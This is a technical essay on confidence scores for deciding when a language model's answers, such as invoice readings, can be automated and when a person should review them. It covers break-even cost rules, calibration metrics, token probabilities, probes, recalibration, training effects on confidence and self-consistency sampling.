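# Single-model confidence, repeated sampling and model ensembles for deciding when a language model's answer can be automated

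## When a model's answer can be used without review

A large language model is a program that produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Organisations use these models to answer customers' questions, sort correspondence and extract data from documents. The models make mistakes, often as fluently as they give correct answers, so an organisation has to decide which answers to act on directly and which a person should check first. It can base that decision on a confidence score, a number attached to each answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct.

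A company might use a model to read its suppliers' invoices. The model returns the supplier's name, the invoice number, the tax and the total due, and the company's software pays the total. Some misreadings matter much more than others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) contrasts a wrong letter in a passage of narrative with a reading that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. The company could pay every invoice as the model reads it, but that would let all such errors through. It could instead have clerks check every invoice, but their hours would limit how many it can process. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes a middle option called a gate, where the software acts on answers that score at or above a threshold and sends the rest to a person.

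The score can come from a single model, such as from the probabilities of the tokens it generated or from a confidence rating it generates when prompted. It can also come from repeated sampling, where the company gives one model the same question several times and counts how often the answers match, or from agreement among different models. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) compares these options in a closely related setting, where a small model passes hard questions to a larger model instead of to a clerk.

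The score, whatever its source, has to measure confidence in the exact output that the gate releases. If a payment depends on five invoice fields, each with a 99% chance of being correct, and errors in the fields are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Lonkar makes the same point about tokens, noting that high confidence in the digits of an amount does not make it likely that the model has put the amount in the right column.

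### The break-even rule

Let q be the probability that an answer is correct, C the cost of acting on a wrong answer, R the cost of a review and r the reviewer error rate, meaning the chance that an answer is still wrong after review. Automating the answer has an expected cost of (1 − q)C. Sending it to review costs R for the clerk's time plus rC for the errors that survive. Automation is cheaper when (1 − q)C < R + rC, and dividing by C and rearranging gives

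q > 1 − r − R/C

Lonkar proves this condition for fields in financial documents. Suppose a wrong payment costs the company $50 to find and correct, a review costs $2, and 1% of reviewed invoices are still wrong. Automation and review then cost the same when the model's answer has a 1 − 0.01 − 2/50 = 0.95 probability of being correct. At that probability, automation costs $2.50 per invoice in expected errors, and review also costs $2.50, made up of $2.00 for the review and $0.50 in expected errors.

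The threshold depends heavily on the cost of an error. The company should automate anything above 0.79 if an error costs $10, but only what is above 0.986 if it costs $500. If an error costs no more than the review, review is never worth its cost. However costly an error becomes, the threshold stays below 1 − r, here 0.99, because above that point the clerk's version of the invoice is less reliable than the model's.

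That ceiling depends on the strong assumption that r is the same for every reviewed answer. A clerk who mostly confirms what is on the screen will instead miss some share m of the model's errors, and the expected cost of review becomes R + m(1 − q)C. With m at 20%, the break-even point in the example is again 0.95, but there is no longer a ceiling, and reviewing every answer is worthwhile if errors are costly enough. Deciding which description fits requires data on reviewers, and Lonkar recommends measuring both how often they accept a model's errors and how often they spoil its correct answers.

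The break-even rule above is Chow's rule with c = r + R/C, which is 0.05 for the invoices. As given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of a rejection and an error costs 1. The approach goes back at least to 1957, when Chow, writing about machines that recognise printed characters, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace research on models that may decline to answer back to papers that Chow and Hellman published separately in 1970.

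Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With c at 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A company with a threshold of 0.95 therefore needs a score that distinguishes 0.90 from 0.97, even if it confuses 0.3 with 0.6. Chow also assumed that the probabilities were known, but they seldom are, and estimating them is most of the difficulty in building a gate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimated probabilities contained significant errors.

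### Coverage and selective risk

Machine-learning researchers study gates as selective prediction or selective classification. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that outputs 1 to keep it or 0 to withhold it. Coverage is the share of all answers that the gate automates, and selective risk is the error rate among the automated answers. If the company automates 600 of 1,000 invoices and 30 of the 600 are wrong, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 5%. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes the essence of selective classification, or classification with a reject option, as giving up coverage to gain accuracy.

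The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves from its highest to its lowest setting. Raising the threshold never increases coverage and usually lowers selective risk, but Lonkar notes that the lower risk is not guaranteed. If a few wrong answers have the highest scores, the strictest threshold has the worst error rate. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, minus the area for an ideal score that withholds every wrong answer before any correct one.

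*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the risk-coverage curve. An organisation can set the highest selective risk it will tolerate and maximise coverage, or set the coverage it needs and minimise selective risk. A company with a fixed number of clerks to review answers is in effect setting coverage.

Both procedures differ from the break-even rule, because selective risk is an average over all automated answers and the break-even rule applies to each answer separately. Suppose 500 invoices each have a 0.99 chance of being correct and another 200 each have a 0.90 chance. Automating all 700 produces 25 expected errors, a selective risk of 3.6%, which is within a 5% target. But each of the 200 costs $5.00 in expected errors if automated and $2.50 if reviewed, so automating them costs the company an expected $500 more than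 reviewing them. A target for selective risk makes sense where a regulator or a contract sets one. Where the aim is to minimise cost, the threshold should be the chance of being correct at which an answer's expected error cost equals the cost of reviewing it.

### Measuring the score itself

Scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are correct. About 90% of answers with a score of 0.9, for example, should be correct. The common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against score. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

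AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. Because AUROC measures ranking, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it, even if the scores become badly calibrated.

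The Brier score combines the two properties. For each answer, take the difference between the score and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), square it, and average over all answers. Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that this average splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas and a short derivation. Group the answers by score. Write n for the number of answers in a group, N for the total, P for the group's score, a for its observed accuracy and ā for the accuracy over all answers. Then

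- reliability = Σ (n/N)(a − P)²
- resolution = Σ (n/N)(a − ā)²
- uncertainty = ā(1 − ā)

Reliability here is an error term, so zero is best. It is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between score and accuracy. Resolution measures how well the score separates groups of answers with different rates of correctness. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so it is the same for every scoring method applied to the same answers. Siegert also shows that the reliability term equals the improvement in the Brier score when each score is replaced with the accuracy observed at that score, and that resolution is the remaining advantage over giving every answer the overall accuracy as its score.

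If the evaluator has to bin continuous scores, the parts of the decomposition no longer add up exactly, because scores vary within each bin. Resolution also doesn't depend on whether higher scores go with correct or wrong answers. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) observes that a score that is exactly backwards, 0 for every correct answer and 1 for every wrong one, has the highest possible resolution. The reversal would show up in the AUROC, which would be 0.

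### Why calibration alone does not make a gate

Suppose a model reads 800 of 1,000 invoices correctly. A score of 0.8 for every invoice is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives the gate no basis for treating invoices differently. Now suppose the score is 0.95 for 600 invoices, of which 570 are read correctly, and 0.575 for the other 400, of which 230 are read correctly. These scores are just as well calibrated, and their resolution is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.225², or about 0.034.

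A third score further divides the group of 600 invoices into 400 scored 0.99, of which 396 are correct, and 200 scored 0.87, of which 174 are correct. The table compares all three scores under the costs used earlier, where the break-even point is 0.95 and reviewing every invoice costs $2,500, including the cost of errors that remain after review.

| Scores for the 1,000 invoices | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | AUROC | Cost with gate |
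|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all at 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | $2,500 |
| 600 at 0.95, 400 at 0.575 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.126 | 0.78 | $2,500 |
| 400 at 0.99, 200 at 0.87, 400 at 0.575 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.124 | 0.81 | $1,700 |

The second score is as well calibrated as the first and has much better resolution, Brier score and AUROC, but it saves no money because its best group is exactly at the break-even point. If the cost of a review rose to $3, the threshold would fall to 0.93 and the same score would save $600. The third score has only slightly better resolution and AUROC than the second, but it saves $800. A gate needs a score with resolution, but it saves money only if the score separates answers near and above the gate's threshold.

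Alves and Vermeersch found this pattern in real answers. They tested a small open model with two billion parameters on 10,705 questions, and it answered 81% correctly. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set where the answer appears in a given passage. One of the scores they compared was verbalized confidence, a number the model generates to rate its confidence in its own answer. Its ECE was 0.07, level with the best of the eight methods, but its resolution was only 0.012, and it took just eight distinct values across all the answers. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations, had a much worse ECE of 0.22 but a resolution of 0.064. With the threshold set so that 95% of automated answers were correct, the probe allowed 62.1% of the work to be automated, while verbalized confidence allowed none.

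The probe's calibration error was also easy to repair. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps raw scores to probabilities, reduced the probe's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. Because this mapping is monotone, it preserves the order of the scores and therefore doesn't change AUROC or the set of answers that a gate can release at any given coverage. After rescaling, all eight methods had an ECE of at most 0.020 and differed mainly in how well they separated correct answers from wrong ones. No monotone rescaling could have corrected verbalized confidence's poor separation. Before rescaling, the probe's Brier score was 0.16, no better than that of a constant guess, so a buyer who compared raw Brier scores would have rejected the most useful method. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) treats areas under selective-prediction curves as measures of discrimination because rescaling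 doesn't change them.

How much calibration matters depends on how the organisation sets its threshold. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* rates AUROC as less useful for deployment than a score whose numbers mean what they say. For one gate with one threshold, chosen by checking a sample of labelled answers, this seems to me the wrong emphasis:

 the probe reached 95% accuracy at a raw threshold of 0.53, and the gate worked although the number 0.53 did not mean what it appeared to mean. Calibration becomes indispensable when costs differ from one answer to the next. If a wrong invoice number costs $10 and a wrong bank account $500, the company needs thresholds of 0.79 and 0.986 and has to read the score as a probability at both. ECE can mislead here too, because it pools everything. A score that is too high on handwritten invoices and too low on printed ones may look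 calibrated overall, and a single rescaling curve cannot correct the two groups in opposite directions. Lonkar therefore recommends reporting calibration separately by type of document and by how serious an error would be.

AUROC also pools results over every possible threshold, including many that a strict gate would never use. In the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.88 for the probe. At a 90% accuracy target, 71.8% of answers could be automated using the log-probability and 85.5% using the probe. At a 95% target, the figures were 15.4% and 62.1%. A separate model built to output a probability of correctness was very well calibrated but had an AUROC of only 0.74, and its coverage fell from 57.3% at the 90% target to 0.2% at 95%. In each case, coverage fell because a few wrong answers were among the highest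 scored. These figures come from one small model and essentially one dataset, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to larger models, but it follows from AUROC's definition that it can hide such gaps.

Phillips and colleagues found the same weakness in a different kind of score. They tested four models of three to eight billion parameters, using scores based on how uncertain or varied a model's output was. For one of these models, on biomedical questions, no threshold on such scores brought the error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly every answer. When the researchers tuned the threshold to a strict target on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions stayed well above that target. They propose measuring the average gap between the target error rate and the actual rate on new data. An organisation would separately have to work out how many labelled answers it needs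 before it can trust this figure.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model may have a 70% chance of being right about an invoice total because the scan is smudged and a digit could be a 3 or an 8. Uncertainty like this, which comes from ambiguity or chance in the question, is called aleatoric. The model may also have a 70% chance because the invoice follows a national format that was rare in its training data. That uncertainty is called epistemic, because it comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

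Hendrickx and colleagues divide the reasons for rejecting an input slightly differently. Their novelty rejection covers inputs too unlike the training data, which is a case of epistemic uncertainty. Their ambiguity rejection covers cases where the input does not determine the answer, which is aleatoric uncertainty, and cases where the type of model is too simple to represent the true relationship. More training data of the same sort does not help in either ambiguous case, but a more expressive model may help in the second.

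The distinction does not affect the break-even rule, which uses only the total probability q, but it does affect what happens after the gate. A clerk who looks at the same smudged scan may do no better than the model, which raises r, or may have to telephone the supplier, which raises R. The clerk can easily read the unfamiliar format, and a second model trained on different data might also read it correctly. The unfamiliar format is also more dangerous for a gate that relies on one model, because the model can misread it and still produce a high score, in which case the error passes the threshold and no clerk sees it.

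## Confidence read from a single model

The simplest confidence score comes from the probabilities that a model already computes as it chooses each token. An organisation can also prompt the model to judge or rate its own answer, or read the activations inside the network. Each method needs only one answer and at most one further pass through a model.

### Token probabilities

Let x be the input and y₁ … yₙ the tokens of the answer. The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum

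log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Exponentiating the sum gives the product of the token probabilities, which is the model's probability of generating exactly that string. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so a long supplier name scores below a short one even if the model reads both equally well. To correct for this, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, divide by the number of tokens before exponentiating:

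score = exp[(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)]

A model's confidence in an answer can be calculated as the product of the token probabilities or as their geometric mean. Suppose an invoice total takes four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.99, where the third is a smudged digit. The product is 0.58 and the geometric mean is 0.87. One wrong digit makes the whole total wrong, so the product is the better warning here. The geometric mean suits answers whose length varies for reasons unrelated to correctness.

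Either version fails if it includes text around the answer. If the model writes the total inside a sentence, adding sixteen routine tokens at 0.999 each, the geometric mean rises from 0.87 to 0.97 and passes a threshold of 0.95, although the digit is as doubtful as before. If the model is evenly split between two ways of opening the sentence, the product halves, although the total is no less certain. The software therefore has to score only the answer's tokens, which it can locate, for instance, by having the model put the answer in a fixed field.

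Isolating the answer is not enough for reasoning models, which generate a long passage of working before they answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, averaged the probabilities of the tokens between two answer markers and got an ECE of 0.36 on the kind of question used in training. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the final tokens mostly copy a decision it has already made. If r is the reasoning and a the answer, the score measures p(a | x, r), whereas the model's overall probability of giving that answer is

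p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(a | x, r), summed over every possible r

A single pass gives one term of that sum. The copied answer was still informative. Its AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of the seven methods that Damani and colleagues compared on those questions, so much of the error was in the scale of the score, which an organisation can correct. On unfamiliar question sets, the AUROC fell to 0.60.

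The probability can also be too low, because a model may divide it among different wordings of one answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that could name the capital of France as "Paris" or "It's Paris". If three such wordings had probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.15, the most likely wording would score only 0.45, although the model gave Paris a total probability of 0.95. Fixed answer options avoid this problem. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) labelled the options with letters and had the model reply with a letter, so each answer was a single token. Their largest models were well calibrated in that format across a wide range of subjects, but replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. An organisation can use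 the format directly to sort correspondence into a dozen categories, but not to extract names or write replies.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues also turned open-ended answers into a choice between two options. The model first answers the question. In a second pass it receives the question and the proposed answer, with a prompt to judge whether the answer is true or false, and the score is the probability of the token for "true":

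P(True) = p("True" | question, proposed answer, prompt)

The model is now choosing between two labels, so different wordings of the original answer no longer split the probability. In tests on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code, a 52-billion-parameter model with twenty worked examples in its prompt was more accurate on the questions where P(True) exceeded 0.5 than on the full set. Including examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

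The second pass uses the same network as the first, so a gap in what the model has learned affects both. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to overrate the plausibility of their own samples, which makes those samples harder for them to judge than other text.

### Verbalized confidence

Verbalized confidence requires only the model's text output. The prompt asks for a confidence number along with the answer, and software reads the number from the output. If the model responds to prompt x with reasoning r, answer a and confidence c, in that order, then c is a sample from p(c | x, r, a). The model generates c as it does any other text, so the procedure doesn't ensure that c matches how often the model is right.

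Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three modestly sized open models on a set of mathematics problems. Nearly all of the models' stated confidence ratings fell on a few high values, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. The pattern was the same for wrong answers as for correct ones.

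Models can also express confidence in words such as "probably" or "might". Tao and colleagues had a separate model rate how much hesitation each response's wording conveyed. The ratings worked well overall, but the results for small models need careful interpretation. The rating model gave high uncertainty scores to responses that ignored the instructions, many of which were wrong, so the scores partly detected malformed output.

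Ratings are even weaker when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with outside tools. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

### Probes

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called a hidden state or activation. A probe takes one of these lists as its input. In its simplest form, with h as the hidden state, it is

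score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The organisation runs the model on questions with known answers, records h and whether each answer was correct, and fits the weights w and the constant b. Scoring an answer then takes a single multiplication and sum.

A probe can use information that doesn't appear in the model's text. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to insert a marker at doubtful points in its reasoning, then trained a probe on the hidden states around the first marker. The probe predicted when the final answer would be wrong, and its signal was strongest in the middle layers. Layer choice may partly explain why results with probes vary so much. The linear probe of Damani and colleagues read only the final layer and had an AUROC of 0.55 on the training task. The probe of Alves and Vermeersch reached 0.88, but with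 a different model and on reading comprehension.

A probe can also run before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on the network to predict P(IK), the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. Trained only on trivia, it still helped separate the arithmetic and coding questions the model could answer from those it could not, but its probabilities for these tasks were poorly calibrated. A probe fitted to invoices may likewise need new labels before it can score contracts. It also needs refitting when the model changes, because its weights are fitted to one network's activations.

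### Levels of access

How well a model is instrumented depends on which of these quantities an organisation can read. Tao and colleagues sort methods similarly, but exclude those that use internal states because users of deployed models often cannot access those states.

| Access | Scores available from one answer | What the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | verbalized confidence, as a number or in words | any model it can prompt |
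| Token probabilities | also token log-probability and P(True) | an interface that returns probabilities for the answer's tokens |
| Activations | also probes | the model's weights, or a host that returns hidden states |

An organisation that receives only text can still ask the model whether an answer is true or false, but it gets back one word instead of the probability that P(True) would give. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, allow all three levels of access if the organisation runs them itself. If it rents the same model from a hosting company, it gets only what the host returns.

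OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decide what their interfaces return, and this can differ between a company's reasoning models and its other models or change with a new release. A buyer therefore has to check the documentation for the exact model and mode it will use, to confirm that any probabilities cover the tokens of the final answer and are available with reasoning switched on. Even then, a reasoning model's answer tokens have the copying problem described above. One well-instrumented model may therefore be enough for a buyer with access to activations but not for one who sees only text, and evidence gathered at one level of access does not settle the question at another.

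### Recalibration on labelled answers

Recalibration corrects the scale of a score using answers that a person has already checked. Lin and colleagues trace the approach to Platt in 1999 and to Zadrozny and Elkan in 2002. The three common methods each learn a curve that maps raw scores to probabilities.

Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. For a choice among options, it divides the model's raw output for each option by T before converting the outputs to probabilities. For a score s that an answer is correct, it converts s to log-odds, z = log[s/(1 − s)], divides by T, and converts the result back to a score, σ(z/T). A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. For example, T = 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a raw score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1.

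Suppose the company checks 1,000 invoices and finds the following.

| Raw score | Invoices | Correct | Observed accuracy | Score after scaling with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 300 | 200 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 225 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.98 | 400 | 350 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

T = 2 fits this invented sample exactly. With a break-even point of 0.95, a gate that used the raw scores would automate the 400 invoices scored at 0.98. One in eight of those is wrong. After scaling, the gate would automate none of them. A raw score would have to reach about 0.997 to correspond to a 0.95 chance of being correct, and the company would need labelled invoices in that range before relying on the curve there.

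Platt scaling adds a second parameter, b, and computes confidence as σ(az + b). The added constant lets it correct a score of 0.5 when answers with that score are correct 70% of the time. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it always leaves 0.5 unchanged. Platt scaling also works on scores that did not start as probabilities, such as an average log-probability.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the score rises. Where the observed accuracy does fall from one group to the next, it averages the two groups, and it repeats this until no falls remain. If equal-sized groups with rising scores have accuracies of 0.55, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.88, it merges the middle two and assigns 0.55, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.88. It can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more labelled answers than the other two methods. It also gives merged groups the same score, so a gate can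 no longer separate them.

Confidence expressed in words has to be converted to probabilities with a table rather than a curve. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, first compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite". When they applied that table to GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that wrong answers tended to get slightly higher confidence than correct ones. "Possible", for example, often indicated much less uncertainty when a model used it than when a person did. The researchers then fitted a separate value for each expression to the model's record of correct and wrong answers. Across the models and datasets they tested, the fitted table outperformed other methods that use a single response.

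When labels are scarce, an earlier version of a model may help adjust its confidence. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a method that does this with the version from before the final stages of training, without changing the finished model's parameters.

All these repairs work only on answers like those used to fit them. Damani and colleagues trained a full-sized classifier to predict whether another model's answers were correct. Its ECE was 0.07 on the task it was trained on and averaged 0.24 across six others.

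### What training does to the scores

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then adjust it in post-training so that it follows instructions, suits human preferences or solves problems more reliably. Early studies suggested that base models were well calibrated and that post-training distorted their probabilities in a correctable way. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tuned on human preferences looked miscalibrated, but that a single temperature adjustment largely fixed this on several tests. Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report among the evidence that base models' next-token probabilities are calibrated, and Damani and colleagues cite it for the claim that reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that when GPT-4 gave its chosen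 option on medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that follows, so shifting some probability to other answers would reduce the penalty. A well-trained base model should already have made such easy corrections, but it can make them only if it can predict which answer it will reach before it generates the first token. The researchers proved part of this argument and tested the whole argument on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, measuring confidence by repeated sampling and grouping answers by meaning. Base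 models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step, which makes the answer hard to predict at the start. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated either.

#### Rewards for correctness alone

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and rewards correct ones. This favours concentrating probability on one answer. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. A model that generates A and B in those proportions earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while one that always generates A earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still wrong 40% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same tendency of models to put much of their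 probability on single outputs.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. During training, its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, which is hard to reconcile with such high averages for long solutions, so the rise in confidence is more informative than the values themselves. The reward does nothing to preserve uncertainty, but they go too far in stating that every optimal model would put all its probability on one correct response, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward.

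Verbalized confidence is affected differently. Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter base model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The table gives the ECE of the models' verbalized confidence on tasks like those used in training and on other tasks.

| Reward used in training | Damani, trained task | Damani, other tasks | Wang, trained task | Wang, other tasks |
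|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| correctness and Brier score | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

In both studies, rewarding correctness alone lowered the ECE on the trained task and raised it elsewhere. The ECE fell on the trained task because more answers were correct, and better confidence ratings contributed little. After this training, Damani and colleagues' model answered 63.0% of the trained task correctly with an ECE of 0.37, and 53.9% of the other tasks with an ECE of 0.46. A model with the same accuracy that claimed certainty about every answer would have the same ECEs. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50 in both cases.

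Tao and colleagues' results appear to contradict this. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than base models on a hard multiple-choice test, with each of the three scores the researchers used. Switching on the reasoning mode improved calibration further, and across representative models it cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) attributes such gains to models exploring alternatives, checking results and backtracking as they reason.

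The two sets of findings come from different comparisons. Tao and colleagues compared released models that had been through several kinds of post-training, while Ma and colleagues and Damani and colleagues isolated the effect of one reward. A base model may also be bad at following a request for a confidence rating, which would make any instruction-tuned model look better. A model that is better calibrated than a base model can still be poorly calibrated, since Wang and colleagues found ratings bunched at high values in a released model from the same Qwen3 family. An organisation cannot infer a model's calibration from the fact that it reasons, and has to measure that calibration on its own questions.

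#### Rewards for stating the right confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that confidence counts. The model generates an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which is highest at q = p. Stating the true probability is therefore the best policy, and it earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

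The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier term alone, a calibrated answer with probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, so an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns more than any answer about which the model is unsure. A logarithmic score in place of the Brier term causes the same problem even with the reward for correctness. An answer with an even chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while one certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper scoring rules, meaning that the true probability is always the best one to report. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted reward works with any proper scoring rule whose penalty is bounded. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*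 (2026) sets out more general conditions and describes rewards designed to favour overconfidence or underconfidence.

Damani and colleagues found that accuracy on the trained task was only slightly lower than with the correctness reward, at 62.1% against 63.0%. Guo and colleagues used the same reward, written in expanded form as 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. Their model's ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its errors with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Before training, the network's late layers pushed confidence ratings up for correct and wrong answers alike, but after training they pushed the ratings down for many wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the model already contained a signal of its own reliability and that training taught it to express that signal.

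Ma and colleagues dispute that the combined reward of Damani and colleagues improves calibration without lowering accuracy. They report lower accuracy with it and argue that in an overconfident model, the changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. They instead apply one reward to the reasoning and another to the confidence rating, so that neither interferes with the other. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on the same base model as Ma and colleagues and did not find the loss in accuracy. Accuracy on mathematics was 65.3% with the combined reward, 64.7% with separate rewards and 64.2% with a reward for correctness alone. Any trade-off may therefore depend on details of training.

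Wang and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning can only reward ratings the model generates. If a model rates nearly everything at 0.95, it rarely generates 0.3 and so rarely learns when 0.3 is right. In their tests with the combined reward, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They therefore added a stage of ordinary training, before the reinforcement learning, on examples with a wide range of ratings. Each example's target was halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that response (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). For a question the model gets right 60% of the time, a correct response has a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The added stage lowered the ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other tasks. An average error of 0.18 is far too large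 for a gate that has to distinguish 0.90 from 0.97, so even a model trained this way needs recalibration on the organisation's own answers.

### Errors the model has learned firmly

Suppose a model has learned to read a full stop in a number as a decimal point, and an invoice from Germany gives the total as 1.250, meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty. The model reads it as 1.25. The scan is clear, so the tokens have high probabilities. The model misreads the number in the same way when it judges its answer for P(True), so it confirms the answer, and its verbalized rating is as high as usual. A probe could catch the error if its training data contained enough such invoices and the activations differed on them, but a probe trained on smudged digits has not been trained to detect it.

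Recalibration does not remove these errors either. If 1,000 invoices score 0.99 and 30 of them are German invoices that the model misreads, accuracy in the group is 97%. Recalibration lowers every score to 0.97, which is perfectly calibrated but still above the threshold of 0.95, so the gate automates all 1,000. The 30 errors cost $1,500 at $50 each. Reviewing just those 30 invoices would have cost $75, including the cost of any errors the review missed, so a further signal that identified them would be worth up to $1,425.

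## Agreement among repeated samples and among several models

As a further signal, the company can repeat the question and check whether the answers match. It can ask the same model again to see how much the answer depends on chance, or ask other models to see how much it depends on which model the company chose.

### Self-consistency

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so one prompt can lead to different answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this variation to raise accuracy. They had a model reason through each question many times and took the most common final answer:

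chosen answer = the a with the largest Σ 1(aᵢ = a), summed over samples 1 … k

Here 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise. With 40 samples per question, PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, went from 56.5% to 74.4% correct on school mathematics problems.

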